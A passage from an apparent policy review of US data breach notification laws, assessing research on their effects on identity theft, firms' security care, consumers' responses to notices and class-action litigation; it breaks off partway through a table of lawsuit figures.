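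Many provisions also took effect together. New York's law took effect in December 2005 and required notice to a regulator and to credit bureaus, with no low-risk exemption. Florida introduced both kinds of notice and a deadline on the same day in July 2014. Kesari estimates each provision separately and controls for factors such as age, education and internet access, but not for the other provisions. If reports changed in Florida after July 2014, one cannot tell from this method which of the three provisions was responsible.

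The largest reduction, 11.46 percent (rounded to about 10 percent in the article's summary), is for laws that cover encrypted data. These laws typically require notice when an intruder takes encrypted data along with the key needed to read it. This requirement seems unlikely to prevent twice as much identity theft as a state's first breach law. Kesari suggests that it led companies to adopt encryption, but the exemption for encrypted data already gave them a reason to do so. The new requirement mainly gave them a reason to protect the key.

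The most surprising result is that reports increased where the law has no low-risk exemption. This result has the best match of all, but it comes from few states. Kesari lists seven states and Washington, D.C. as having no exemption, then drops California for lack of early data. Washington's rule dates only from 2020, which leaves about six states with a usable record. Sullivan and Maniff found the opposite, with more identity theft where an exemption existed. Kesari attributes the disagreement to different years and statistical methods.

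Kesari gives two reasons why an exemption could help. A company usually has to investigate a breach before it can claim the exemption, and the investigation may improve its security. The company may also protect data better in advance so that it can avoid sending a damaging notice. If the argument about needless notices is right, an exemption might also help because people who receive fewer letters are less likely to ignore the important ones. The complaint data do not show which of these explanations are correct.

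More notices could also prompt more complaints. Kesari doubts this, partly because reports did not rise after states passed their first laws. But even if the notices did prompt more complaints, total reports could have fallen if the laws also prevented enough thefts.

Kesari puts the national cost of having no exemption at $345 million, which appears to be an arithmetic error. For the other provisions, Kesari multiplies the change in reports by a population of 330 million and a cost of $6,900 per theft. The same calculation gives about $117 million for having no exemption.

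Requiring companies to notify a regulator has the best support of any single provision. Kesari associates it with less identity theft, as do Sullivan and Maniff, and Kesari still finds a reduction after removing the poorly matched states. Publicity is probably not the reason, since Bisogni and Asghari found no clear further reduction in states where the attorney general publishes the notices. If notifying the regulator does help, it may be because regulators investigate companies or warn consumers, or because companies expect them to.

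### Complaints and actual thefts

All of these studies count complaints, which represent a small share of identity thefts. Romanosky and colleagues cite the research firm Javelin's estimate of 8.9 million victims in 2005. Their FTC data contain 247,747 complaints for that year, or about 2.8 for every 100 victims.

So few victims complain to the FTC that a rise in their share from 2.78 to 2.96 percent would hide a 6 percent fall in the number of victims. A similar fall in the share would make a law look successful even if it had prevented no thefts. This could happen if notices led victims to use a company's free monitoring service instead of complaining to the FTC.

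Romanosky and colleagues tried to correct for growing awareness of identity theft by counting how often two newspapers in each state used the phrase, and their estimate held up. But newspaper coverage is a weak proxy for a letter telling someone that their own data are missing and where to report fraud.

The complaints also underrepresent misuse of existing credit card accounts. According to the 2008 version of the Romanosky study, about 45 percent of victims in a government survey for 2005 reported such misuse. It made up only 11 or 12 percent of FTC complaints, presumably because many victims call their bank and never contact a federal agency. A law that led people to replace stolen cards quickly could therefore prevent a lot of fraud with little effect on the complaint data.

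### How much identity theft comes from breaches

A breach law can have only a limited effect on identity theft if most thieves get their information from sources other than breaches. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Personal Information* (2007) examined the 24 largest breaches that the news media reported between January 2000 and June 2005 and linked four of them to later fraud. Three led to fraud on existing accounts and one to the opening of new accounts, as described in InformationWeek's *Link Between Data Breaches And ID Theft Unclear, GAO Reports*. GAO found no evidence of identity theft in 18 others, according to the trade publication insideARM.

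The 18 breaches may still have caused harm. GAO relied on press coverage and private organizations' records because the government had no comprehensive data on breaches. Victims often cannot tell where a thief got their details, particularly when several companies have lost the same Social Security number. In one FTC survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 56 percent of victims did not know how the theft had happened.

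Estimates of the share of identity theft that comes from breaches vary widely. Bisogni and Asghari cite a Javelin survey of victims who knew how thieves had obtained their information. Of these, 43 percent named routes such as a lost or stolen wallet, and 11 percent named a data breach. Romanosky uses a rough figure of 20 percent, while the 2011 article attributes up to 35 percent of thefts with a known source to breaches. Romanosky and colleagues also cite a review of Secret Service cases and report that 26.5 percent of those with a known source began at a business, while Bisogni and Asghari report 50 percent for what appears to be the same review.

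These shares help show whether the estimated effects are plausible. The 2011 article describes its result as a 6.1 percent reduction in identity theft *caused by data breaches*, but the researchers measured all reported identity theft. They argue in the manuscript that this makes no difference if the laws affect only thefts that begin with a breach, but that is true only of the number of thefts prevented, not the percentage.

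Suppose a state has 1,000 identity thefts a year, 200 of them from breaches. A 6.1 percent reduction in all thefts means 61 fewer thefts. If all 61 would have come from breaches, the law would have prevented 30.5 percent of breach-related thefts. The table repeats this calculation for three of the estimates.

| Share of thefts that breaches cause | Needed for a 2.5% total fall (Bisogni and Asghari) | Needed for a 6.1% total fall (Romanosky and colleagues) | Needed for an 11.46% total fall (Kesari, encrypted data) |
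|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 23% of breach-related thefts | 55% | 104% |
| 20% | 13% | 31% | 57% |
| 35% | 7% | 17% | 33% |

If breaches cause only 11 percent of identity theft, the 2011 estimate implies that notification prevented more than half of all breach-related thefts. The encryption estimate would be impossible, since it would require preventing more breach-related thefts than took place. Notices can also protect people against other thefts, since someone who freezes their credit file after a breach is safer if a thief later steals their wallet. Even so, reductions of about 10 percent seem too large unless breaches cause much more identity theft than victims realize.

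Estimates of the money saved depend on the same question. In the manuscript, Romanosky and colleagues multiply a 5.7 percent reduction by the average number of reports a year and by $6,383 stolen per victim, which gives about $87 million. Romanosky's later calculation attributes 20 percent of $40 billion in total losses to breaches and takes 6 percent of that, which gives $480 million. Applying the 6 percent to all identity theft, which is what the regression measured, would give $2.4 billion. None of these figures subtracts what companies spent to comply.

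The number of thefts also does not measure how much each victim loses. Romanosky and colleagues cite a Javelin survey in which losses were 21 percent lower when victims discovered the fraud within the first week. If notices lead people to discover fraud sooner, they could reduce harm without preventing any thefts. But the survey does not establish that notices would reduce losses, because people who discover fraud quickly may also be more careful with their accounts.

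## Whether operators became more careful

Identity theft figures alone cannot show whether operators took more care, so researchers have also studied how promptly companies update their software, whether hospitals encrypt patient records, and how often companies suffer breaches. The changes they find after breach notification laws are mostly small or uncertain. The clearest improvement comes from a different kind of notice, which US water utilities have had to give their customers since the late 1990s.

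### Software updates after California's law

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) measured care by the age of the software on companies' web servers. Vendors often update this software to close security holes, but installing an update takes work and can briefly take a website offline. When the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, saves a web page, it also saves a short technical message that usually includes the version number of the server's software. Murciano-Goroff collected these messages for 213,810 US companies and calculated how many months had passed since each version's release.

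The estimate of the California law's effect uses a much smaller group, about 14,000 to 15,000 websites in the years up to 2005. All of them ran Apache, a free server program that administrators had to update themselves. They belonged to businesses with mostly local customers, such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes. A florist in Ohio probably had no customers in California, and so no duty under the California law, which makes the Ohio florist a reasonable comparison for one in Sacramento.

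After the law, Californian companies ran software that was 0.33 months, or about ten days, newer than Murciano-Goroff estimates it would have been otherwise. The average version was 19 months old, so the change was 1.7 percent. Some companies hid their version number, and different assumptions about them raise the figure to as much as 2.7 percent. The paper's abstract gives a range of 1.8 to 2.8 percent. California was the only state with a law at the time, so other changes there could also explain the difference. Standard errors also tend to be too small when a law covers only one state, so the result is less certain than it looks.

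Murciano-Goroff reports a stronger response, of 6.6 to 7.9 percent, from companies with more than 250 employees. But the published figures are inconsistent. They put the improvement at 0.49 months for smaller companies and 1.53 months for larger ones, which cannot average to 0.33 months across all companies. The figures would be consistent if the difference between the groups had the opposite sign and larger companies made up about 15 percent of the sample. Larger companies would then have been running older software after the law, so the claim that they responded more is unreliable.

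The law had no detectable effect on companies that used Microsoft's server program, but those servers disclosed only the major version, so this method could not detect most security patches.

Even if the ten days are real, they would prevent few breaches. Murciano-Goroff finds that, from 2005 to 2018, companies with older software were more likely to suffer a publicized hack. By that estimate, software 1.7 to 2.7 percent newer would reduce the odds of a hack by only 0.3 to 0.5 percent. (The paper reports that one extra month raises the odds by 18.5 percent, but the model uses the logarithm of age, so the figure applies to software almost three times as old.) Companies may have improved their security in other ways that outsiders cannot see.

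### Encryption in hospitals

Many breach laws exempt encrypted data, so a company can avoid sending notices by encrypting its files. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, followed 4,325 US hospitals from 2005 to 2008. By 2008, 57 percent used encryption software. According to Murciano-Goroff's summary, encryption increased more in states with such an exemption. Miller and Tucker found no similar increase in states where the breach law had an exemption but did not apply to hospitals, which suggests that the law caused the increase.

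Yet hospitals with encryption software were more likely to have a publicized data loss. Their yearly risk was 0.4 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval, 0.14 to 0.65); the average risk was 1.9 percent. Hospitals might adopt encryption because they hold more data worth stealing, so Miller and Tucker used the exemptions to isolate the encryption that the laws had encouraged. They still found more losses. They suggest that staff may take less care with computers they believe to be safe. In 2006, for example, a thief took a laptop with the records of 28,400 patients from the car of a nurse at Troy Beaumont Hospital. The files were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

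More losses may not mean more harm, since a thief can do little with encrypted files without the key. But encryption does not stop employees from misusing records they are allowed to open, and Miller and Tucker found that hospitals with encryption also had more publicized fraud by insiders. The exemption seems to have encouraged hospitals to buy encryption, which excused them from notifying, without making them more careful in general.

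Miller and Tucker found no clear effect of the breach laws themselves on publicized losses. Their estimate is compatible with effects from a fall of about a tenth to a rise of almost a fifth. They also warn that a notification law makes losses easier for journalists and volunteers to find, which could hide a real reduction in losses.

### The dispute over breach counts

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, counted the breaches in each state from 2005 to 2019, using reports that the nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse collected from government agencies and the press. They used difference-in-differences on 765 state-years and found no significant change in the number of breaches or records lost after states passed notification laws. The result was the same for attacks by outsiders and for employees' errors, and it was the same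 for laws that let victims sue.

These results do not rule out a large effect, although Vaaler and Greenwood describe them as precisely estimated nulls, meaning that any effect must be close to zero. They estimate that the laws reduced the number of breaches by 4 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 24 percent fall to a 21 percent rise. For lost records, it runs from a 71 percent fall to a more than fourfold increase. The laws could therefore have prevented a fifth of all breaches, which would be a considerable success, without the study detecting it.

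The claim of precision depends on a generous definition of a negligible effect as anything smaller than 36 percent of a standard deviation. The number of records lost varies so much, from almost none in some state-years to many millions in others, that even an 82 percent reduction would count as negligible. For the number of breaches, Vaaler and Greenwood compare a proportional change with a threshold of 6.75 breaches, so the units do not match.

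Vaaler and Greenwood's choice of comparison states may also hide an effect. When states adopt laws at different times, an ordinary difference-in-differences partly compares new adopters with states that already have a law. If a law takes years to work, the earlier adopters are still improving, which makes the new adopters look worse by comparison. By the usual definitions, such comparisons carry about 85 percent of the weight in the estimate for lost records. The remaining 15 percent compares adopters with states that had not yet adopted a law, and in those comparisons lost records fell by 78 percent. That figure comes without a margin of error and could be mostly noise. Vaaler and Greenwood also tried a newer estimator that avoids the problem and saw no clear drop in lost records, but that estimator has no version suited to their model of breach counts.

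Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, studied individual firms and reached the opposite conclusion. They also used difference-in-differences and the staggered dates of state laws, and found that firms had significantly fewer breaches once a law applied to them. Both cyberattacks and breaches with internal causes fell, and the reduction was greater at firms that relied more on sensitive customer data or held more digital and other intangible assets. Firms subject to a law were also more likely to appoint executives who specialize in IT and to repair IT-related weaknesses in their internal controls. These changes are more direct evidence of care than a count of breaches, although an appointment does not by itself make data safer.

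Buckman, Hashim and colleagues (2019), in *Fool Me Twice?*, studied companies that had already suffered one publicized breach. Using data for 2005 to 2016 from the same source as Vaaler and Greenwood, they found that provisions making a breach more costly reduced later breaches by up to 50 percent, depending on the provision. Kesari, by contrast, found that a right to sue had only a small effect on identity theft. The companies in Buckman and colleagues' study may have been unusually alert to the cost of another breach, so the result may not apply to companies that have never had one.

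| Study | What it compares | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaaler and Greenwood | States with and without a law, 2005–2019 | Breaches in each state | 4% fewer (from 24% fewer to 21% more) |
| Kim and colleagues | Firms subject to a law and firms that are not | Breaches at each firm | Significantly fewer |
| Buckman and colleagues | Previously breached companies under stricter and weaker provisions, 2005–2016 | Later breaches at the same company | Up to 50% fewer |

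The first two studies may conflict less than they appear to. If the laws reduced breaches by 15 percent, for example, a study of firms could detect the change even if the state totals were too noisy to show it.

The studies also give weight to different organizations. Buckman and colleagues calculate that 91.6 percent of the breaches in their data occurred at small and medium-sized businesses or at local organizations such as hospitals and schools. In a state total, a laptop missing from a school counts as much as an attack on a national retailer. Kim and colleagues' evidence on internal controls presumably concerns listed companies, which have to report weaknesses in those controls to investors. If the laws mainly influenced large firms with a lot of customer data, state totals would barely change.

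Determining which laws applied to each company is also difficult. Breach laws protect a state's residents wherever the company is based, but the data Vaaler and Greenwood use often place a breach in the company's home state. A retailer based in a state without a law may therefore already have been subject to California's, which would hide part of the laws' effect.

Greater visibility could also hide a fall in breaches, just as extra complaints could hide a fall in identity theft. Vaaler and Greenwood counted 14 states that began publishing breach notices between 2005 and 2019, some of them when their law took effect. They repeated their analysis without reports from state attorneys general, and separately for health care breaches, where the data come largely from federal records, and again found no significant change. But reporters can also learn of breaches from letters sent to thousands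 of customers, so leaving out the official lists removes only part of the bias.

Notification laws most plausibly made some data-heavy firms more careful and had little effect on most other organizations. Greater visibility cannot explain why Kim and colleagues found fewer breaches, since it would raise their count. Firms that stop looking for breaches would also report fewer, but that would not explain why the same firms hired IT specialists and repaired their controls.

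### Whether customers leave

In a 2008 survey that Miller and Tucker cite, 31 percent of consumers said they would leave a company if a breach affected them. Hydari and colleagues used sales at Home Depot, the largest US home improvement chain, to test whether customers do leave. In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had been stealing card numbers from the chain's registers. Home Depot later put the total at 56 million cards.

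The breach affected the whole chain, so Hydari and colleagues could not compare breached stores with unaffected ones. Instead, they compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, within three miles with 114 that did not. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at stores with a Lowe's nearby, where customers could more easily switch. The study used debit card purchases through one large bank over 20 weeks, about half of them after the news. The estimated difference in sales was zero, and the result was similar with other distances and for stores with high or low sales.

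However, the standard error for log sales is 0.09, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 16 percent fall to a 19 percent rise. The range for visits is narrower, from about 5 percent fewer to 7 percent more. Home Depot's stores took in roughly $80 billion a year, so even a 5 percent loss lasting a year would come to $4 billion. The study makes a mass boycott unlikely, but it cannot rule out a loss large enough to justify a lot of security spending.

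The comparison also measures only the extra loss at stores near a Lowe's. Customers who went to a small hardware store or postponed a project would have reduced sales in both groups. Of the 114 stores with no Lowe's within three miles, 62 had one within six miles, which many customers could easily have driven to.

Customers at another retailer did react. Hydari and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika of a retailer that had a breach in only one of its sales channels. Affected customers spent less in that channel but moved to the retailer's other channels, so it lost less overall than it did in the breached channel. The effect also faded over time. Investors may react more quickly than customers. Miller and Tucker cite an analysis of 225 security breaches in which companies lost an average of 2.1 percent of their market value within two days of the announcement,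 though Vaaler and Greenwood cite later work in which such losses shrank over time.

A breach at one company does not necessarily make its peers more careful. Home Depot was breached with a variant of the malware that criminals had used against Target a year earlier, and Hydari and colleagues note that publicity about the Target breach apparently did not lead Home Depot to improve its security. Target itself became one of the first US companies to adopt chip-and-PIN card technology, according to Buckman and colleagues. Two retailers are weak evidence, but the contrast is consistent with the idea that companies respond more to their own breaches than to those at other companies.

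### Water utilities that had to report violations

The 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act require US water utilities to report each year on the contaminants in their water and any violations of federal standards. The first reports covered 1998. Utilities serving up to 500 people can provide the report on request, while those serving 501 to 9,999 have to publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Utilities serving 10,000 or more must mail it to every customer, and those serving 100,000 or more must also post it online.

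Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 utilities in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They compared the change in violations at utilities large enough to have to mail their reports with the change at smaller ones, allowing for other effects of size. They estimate that requiring utilities to mail reports reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

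Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the work to 46,900 utilities nationwide from 1990 to 2001. They matched each utility above a size threshold with a similar one below it. Among utilities that had to publish their reports, the average number of health violations per year fell by 0.023. Among matched utilities that only had to provide reports on request, it rose by about 0.016. The difference is 0.039, or 31 percent of the publishing group's average of 0.127 before the rule. Their full model gives a similar reduction of about 33 percent, which lasted for at least the four years they observed.

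The national study found less consistent evidence that mailing reports or posting them online reduced violations further. Massachusetts had too few utilities in each size group to estimate the effect of each method separately. Baker and colleagues conclude that disclosure itself matters more than the method, so mailing a notice to every customer may add little to publishing it.

Fear of losing customers cannot explain these results. Nearly every utility is a monopoly in its area, half are publicly owned, and most of the private ones are nonprofits. Baker and colleagues calculate that households would use only about 3 percent less tap water even if they replaced all their drinking water with bottled water. Political pressure could explain the results, but the utilities' response did not vary with customers' income, education, race or party. Baker and colleagues think the reports most likely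 led utilities to improve their procedures, though they had no data to test this.

A utility with a local monopoly also has to give the same customers a new report every year, and its managers cannot blame a rival. A company that sends a breach letter can present the breach as bad luck and may never have to send another letter. The utility's task is also clearer, because federal rules specify which contaminants it must measure and what levels are allowed.

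Regular measurement probably matters most. A utility that misses a scheduled test commits a violation, so it cannot avoid bad news by not looking for it, as a company often can under a breach law.

Some of the 33 percent reduction could still reflect strategic sampling or missing reports instead of cleaner water. Earlier research in Massachusetts found that some utilities had timed or chosen their samples to avoid detecting violations. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationwide, because the evidence is in paper records at tens of thousands of utilities. They found no sign that utilities had reduced microbes by using more disinfectant, which creates by-products that may cause cancer. The national data are also incomplete. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported 76 percent of health violations to the Environmental Protection Agency, but only 16 percent of monitoring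 violations, such as missed tests.

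## What people do when they receive a breach notice

A breach notice helps people protect themselves only if it reaches them and they read it, understand it, believe it and then take a step that prevents a loss. Surveys and credit records suggest that people drop out at every stage. Many change a password or accept free monitoring, but few freeze their credit files, which is the most effective way to stop a thief from opening accounts in their name.

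### Receiving and remembering a notice

*Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 survey of 2,038 US adults from a nationally representative panel. Forty-three percent remembered ever receiving a breach notice, and 26 percent remembered one from the previous year. Among people with family incomes above $100,000, 65 percent remembered a notice, compared with 19 percent in the lowest income group. Wealthier people probably have accounts with more companies, but they may also pay more attention to notices. Before the notice arrived, 44 percent of recipients had already learned of the breach from the media, their bank or suspicious activity they had spotted themselves.

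Surveys that ask about remembered notices miss people who threw the letter away unread. In *Awareness, Intention, (In)Action*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2023) started with recorded breaches instead. In 2020 they asked 413 people in the US for an email address, checked it against Have I Been Pwned, a database of breached accounts, and showed each person up to three breaches that had exposed their data. This produced 792 responses. Participants had not known about 74 percent of these breaches. They recalled hearing of the breach from the company responsible in only 45 responses, or about 6 percent.

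That does not mean that 94 percent of notices failed. Most of the breaches involved passwords, which some state laws did not cover, and the researchers could not tell which companies had sent notices. Participants may also have received notices and forgotten them. Later in the survey, which took only about 13 minutes, the researchers asked participants to pick out a breach they had just read about, and 42 percent of those who had seen one chose "none of these".

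News coverage does not make up for missing notices. *What breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2021) examined the web browsing of 303 people and found that only 16 percent had visited a page about any of six widely publicized security incidents. Few had read even about incidents that probably affected them, such as the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which exposed the data of almost 147 million people. Browsing records do not depend on memory, but they leave out anything people heard on television or from friends.

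### Understanding and believing it

Yixin Zou, a co-author of the Mayer study, had earlier analyzed the letters that companies send after breaches. In Science 2.0's *If you're part of a data breach, you probably don't know it*, Zou explains that the letters often require advanced reading skills and obscure the risks. In the survey by Ablon and colleagues, 18 percent of recipients said the company never told them what kind of data it had lost. Without that information, recipients cannot choose a sensible response, since a stolen card number calls for a new card and a stolen Social Security number calls for a credit freeze.

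But difficult language is probably not the main obstacle. More educated recipients should find the letters easier to read, yet they were less likely to accept free monitoring. Some may already have had monitoring or preferred to check their accounts themselves.

Zou, Mhaidli and colleagues (2018), in *I've Got Nothing to Lose*, interviewed 24 people a few months after the Equifax breach. Equifax had set up a website where people could check whether they were affected, instead of relying on individual letters. Twenty of the 24 knew that one of the big credit bureaus had suffered a breach, but only ten had checked the website. Five of those ten learned that their information "might have been impacted", and most of those five were unsure what "might" meant. One took it for a public relations strategy. Half of the 24 interviewees thought a credit freeze meant freezing their credit cards.

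Fourteen of the 24 interviewees took no protective step, even though most named identity theft as a likely consequence of the breach. Some with low incomes felt they had nothing worth stealing, while a well-off interviewee expected thieves to prefer people with better credit. Others were waiting until something went wrong. Cost also mattered, because each of the three main bureaus typically charged $5 to $10 for a credit freeze at the time. (Freezes became free nationwide in September 2018.) Four people had some kind of freeze, but only one had responded to the breach by placing freezes at all three bureaus. The sample is too small to estimate how common each reaction is among the public.

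The source of the advice seemed to matter. All four interviewees who learned what to do from someone they trusted, such as a colleague or a security expert, followed the advice. News reports mostly made people aware of the breach without leading them to act. Bhagavatula and colleagues found that people took more action after reading articles that discussed an incident constructively, but people who choose such articles may already be more inclined to act. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to send different versions of a notice to randomly chosen recipients and record what each recipient does.

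### What recipients say they did

In the 2015 survey, 51 percent of recipients said they had changed a password or PIN after their latest notice, and 22 percent said they had done nothing. Companies had offered free monitoring or other help in 60 percent of cases, and 62 percent of the people who received an offer said they had accepted it.

Only 11 percent of recipients said they had stopped dealing with the company, while another 23 percent gave it less business. Seventy-seven percent were satisfied with how the company had handled the breach. This is further evidence against the idea that angry customers will force companies to take more care, although some recipients could not easily leave.

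Doing nothing can be reasonable. About half of these breaches involved credit card details, and a bank may replace the card without being asked. One person whose medical information was breached saw nothing useful to do and took no action.

Intentions are a poor guide to what people do. Mayer and colleagues contacted 187 of their participants again after about six months, and 108 replied. They had most often checked financial statements or credit reports and changed passwords, and least often complained to a consumer agency or taken legal action. Those who had not acted as they intended said they had forgotten, thought the effort outweighed the benefit, or felt resigned to breaches. The follow-up was too small for reliable statistical analysis, and it still relied on participants' own accounts.

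### What credit files show

Credit records provide firmer evidence. In October 2012 the South Carolina Department of Revenue announced that a hacker had stolen tax records with 3.8 million Social Security numbers, affecting about 81 percent of the state's residents. The state offered them a year of free credit monitoring. *How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit* (Mikhed and Vogan, 2017) uses a 5 percent sample of US credit files to compare South Carolinians with residents of North Carolina and Georgia, where very few people had lost data.

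More than 29 percent of South Carolinians with a credit file signed up for monitoring within three quarters, which is about 36 percent of victims if only victims signed up. The odds of placing a freeze rose to 34 times those in the neighboring states. But hardly anyone had been placing freezes before, so the increase brought the figure to only about 2 percent of residents in some neighborhoods. Freezes were free in South Carolina, so price cannot explain the low number. The low number of freezes matters because monitoring, unlike a freeze, only alerts victims after a thief has opened an account.

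The response was brief. New credit freezes and fraud alerts, which prompt lenders to verify an applicant's identity, returned to normal within about two quarters. Sign-ups for credit monitoring lasted a quarter longer, probably because the state had extended the deadline.

The public announcement, the free offer and a telephone line for victims evidently prompted much of the response. By November 7, twelve days after the announcement, the monitoring company had already recorded about 693,000 sign-ups. The state did not begin mailing letters until December 10. Mikhed and Vogan suggest that people responded because the letters came on the state's official letterhead, but the timing suggests that the letters were not the main cause.

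News of the breach had almost no effect on people whose data were safe. Residents of North Carolina and Georgia who shared television markets with South Carolinians received the same local news but did not adopt more protection. They were not eligible for the free monitoring, but North Carolinians could have frozen their credit files for free. People seem to act when they learn that a breach affects them personally, whether or not they learn it from a letter.

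It is unclear whether the protection prevented any losses. South Carolinians were no more likely than people in neighboring states to file extended fraud alerts, which require a police report, so either the precautions worked or the thieves made little use of the data.

### Why the figures differ

Estimates of how many people respond to a notice range from about 2 percent to more than 60 percent, largely because they measure different actions among different groups. The table includes two figures that Ablon and colleagues cite for comparison, from the monitoring company Experian and the research firm Ponemon Institute.

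| Source | Group | Step | Share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and colleagues | Recipients who recalled an offer of help | Accepted it | 62% | Own account |
| Ablon and colleagues | Recipients who recalled a notice | Changed a password or PIN | 51% | Own account |
| Ponemon Institute | Consumers offered protection | Accepted it | 29% | Survey |
| Experian | People offered monitoring | Signed up | Often under 10% | Company official |
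| Mikhed and Vogan | South Carolinians with a credit file | Obtained monitoring | 29% | Credit files |
| Mikhed and Vogan | All residents of some neighborhoods | Froze their credit file | About 2% | Credit files |

The 62 percent figure and the lower figures for monitoring could all be accurate, with much of the gap coming from forgotten offers. Perhaps 62 percent of people who remember an offer accept it, and no one else does. The acceptance rate among everyone who received an offer would then be 29 percent if 47 percent remembered it, and 10 percent if 16 percent remembered it.

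Survey respondents may also exaggerate how often they act on a notice. Someone who received three offers and accepted one may remember accepting the latest, and people may be reluctant to admit that they ignored a warning. The response also depends on how serious the breach is. The South Carolina breach exposed Social Security numbers, which are very hard to change, and came with a free offer and a lot of publicity. A letter about a leaked email address would probably get a much weaker response.

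### Whether frequent notices make people ignore them

Many commentators claim that people who receive too many breach notices stop paying attention. Ablon and colleagues report that 51 percent of people who had received a notice in the past year had received more than one. Repeated notices are therefore common, but testing whether they cause fatigue would also have required comparing how people with few and many notices responded. The researchers regard the high acceptance of free monitoring as evidence against apathy. This evidence is inconclusive because people who had stopped noticing the letters would also have been less likely to remember them.

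Some participants in the Mayer study said they were tired of breaches or resigned to them. But they had not known about most of the breaches the researchers showed them, so sending fewer notices would not necessarily make such people more willing to act.

If people responded less to later notices, the reason could be that they were already protected, not that they were ignoring the notices. Some recipients in the 2015 survey declined monitoring because they still had it from an earlier breach, and a credit freeze lasts until the owner lifts it. A fair test would compare people who have received different numbers of earlier notices but face equally serious breaches and have no protection in place.

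Kesari found more identity theft reports in states that require notice of low-risk breaches. Fatigue could explain this, but so could other factors. The South Carolina response suggests that in 2012, nine years after the first breach law, people were not too jaded to react to a serious breach, though they may have become more jaded since.

### Whether a small response is enough

In *Beyond Mandatory*, Zou and Schaub doubt that legally required notices effectively inform people or motivate them to protect themselves. But a cheap notice can be worthwhile even if it motivates few people. The same response can also look like success or failure. In an earlier version of their study, *Out of sight, out of mind*, Mikhed and Vogan called the share of victims who obtained protection "remarkably large". By 2017 they wrote that "only 29 percent" had signed up for monitoring, and suggested that stricter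 security standards might be more efficient than notices.

Suppose a company mails 1,000 letters at $1 each, and 20 recipients freeze their credit files, each spending time worth $20. The total cost is $1,400, so to justify the letters, each freeze must prevent an average loss of at least $70, equivalent to a 7 percent chance of preventing a $1,000 loss. If the company sends emails at 5 cents each instead, the total falls to $450 and the required chance to 2.25 percent. Notices can be worth their cost with a 2 percent response, but only if the breach is serious or the message is very cheap. The threshold would be higher if the estimate included the time the other 980 people spend reading, and lower if it included useful steps other than freezes.

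This calculation also depends on who responds. A notice could be worthwhile on average and still do little for the people who can least afford a loss. In the 2015 survey, women, older people and those with less education were more likely to accept help. But people with low incomes were much less likely to remember a notice, and some Equifax interviewees with little money saw no point in protecting themselves.

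### Protection that requires no response

Companies and banks can protect many people without waiting for them to act. Banks sometimes replace stolen card numbers, and some companies reset the passwords of users whose login details appear in leaked files. A reset protects only the user's account with that company, so users who reuse the password elsewhere still need to know about the breach.

Kesari suggests that states experiment with automatically enrolling people in identity theft protection. This would reach people who forget to sign up and people who mistake the offer for a scam, as one recipient in the 2015 survey did. It could be inexpensive, since some providers charged companies as little as 25 cents per person per year. But that price may depend on most people never using the service, so enrolling everyone could cost more. Automatic enrollment would also give another company sensitive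 data about people who had not agreed to share it, and monitoring would still detect fraud only after it had begun.

A default credit freeze would do more to prevent fraud, but it would inconvenience anyone who wanted a loan. Suppose a breach affects 1,000 people, and 300 of them apply for credit within a year and each spend $20 worth of time lifting the freeze, for a total of $6,000. If each of the 1,000 people would otherwise have a 0.5 percent chance of losing $1,000, the freeze prevents at most $5,000 in losses, less than the inconvenience costs. At a 10 percent chance, it could prevent up to $100,000. Default freezes therefore make sense mainly after serious breaches, and they would not stop crimes that involve no credit check, such as filing a false tax return.

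Zou and colleagues propose a less drastic change, in which a single free request would freeze a person's file at all three main bureaus. Freezing would be easier, but people would still have to ask for it. One interviewee's father had trouble making a purchase because he could not remember the numbers he needed to lift his freeze. A default freeze could put many more people in that position, and those who had missed the notice would not know why the lender had turned them down.

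## Lawsuits after a notice and who ends up paying

Few people freeze their credit files after a breach notice, but lawyers often sue on behalf of those notified. In the United States they usually file a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue for everyone affected. These suits make breaches more expensive for operators, but most victims receive little cash from them. Some companies also avoid writing down what went wrong because they fear being sued.

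### From the notice to a lawsuit

The insurance magazine Leader's Edge (2025) attributes the growth in breach suits partly to notification laws. Public lists of breaches may contribute more to these suits than the letters sent to affected people. According to BakerHostetler's *2026 Data Security Incident Response Report* (2026), a yearly review by a law firm that defends many breached companies, plaintiffs' lawyers watch the websites where state attorneys general and the federal health department list breaches. They often file before the letters go out, hoping to lead the combined case. Some of the plaintiffs they name turn out to have had no data in the breach.

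Most notices do not lead to a suit. BakerHostetler's clients notified people of 482 incidents in 2025, and 68 of these (14 percent) led to at least one suit. Regulators made inquiries about 135 of them. When a client notified fewer than 1,000 people, a suit followed only 4 percent of the time. Most of the companies sued had revenue above $5 billion.

*Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) used more than 230 federal cases from 2000 to 2010 to study which breaches lead to suits. The odds of a suit were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm and six times lower when the company offered free credit monitoring. Defendants also settled 30 percent more often when plaintiffs alleged a financial loss. Companies that offer monitoring may differ from others in ways that also discourage suits. But if the offer itself prevents suits, a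 company can lower its risk of being sued after a breach without having taken more care beforehand.

Lawsuits have become much more common since then. The table's figures come from the *Duane Morris Class Action Review* by Maatman and Riley (2026), two lawyers at the defense firm Duane Morris, and from their separate count of filings.

| Year | Class actions filed | Total of the ten largest data breach settlements |
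|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 604 | $719 million |
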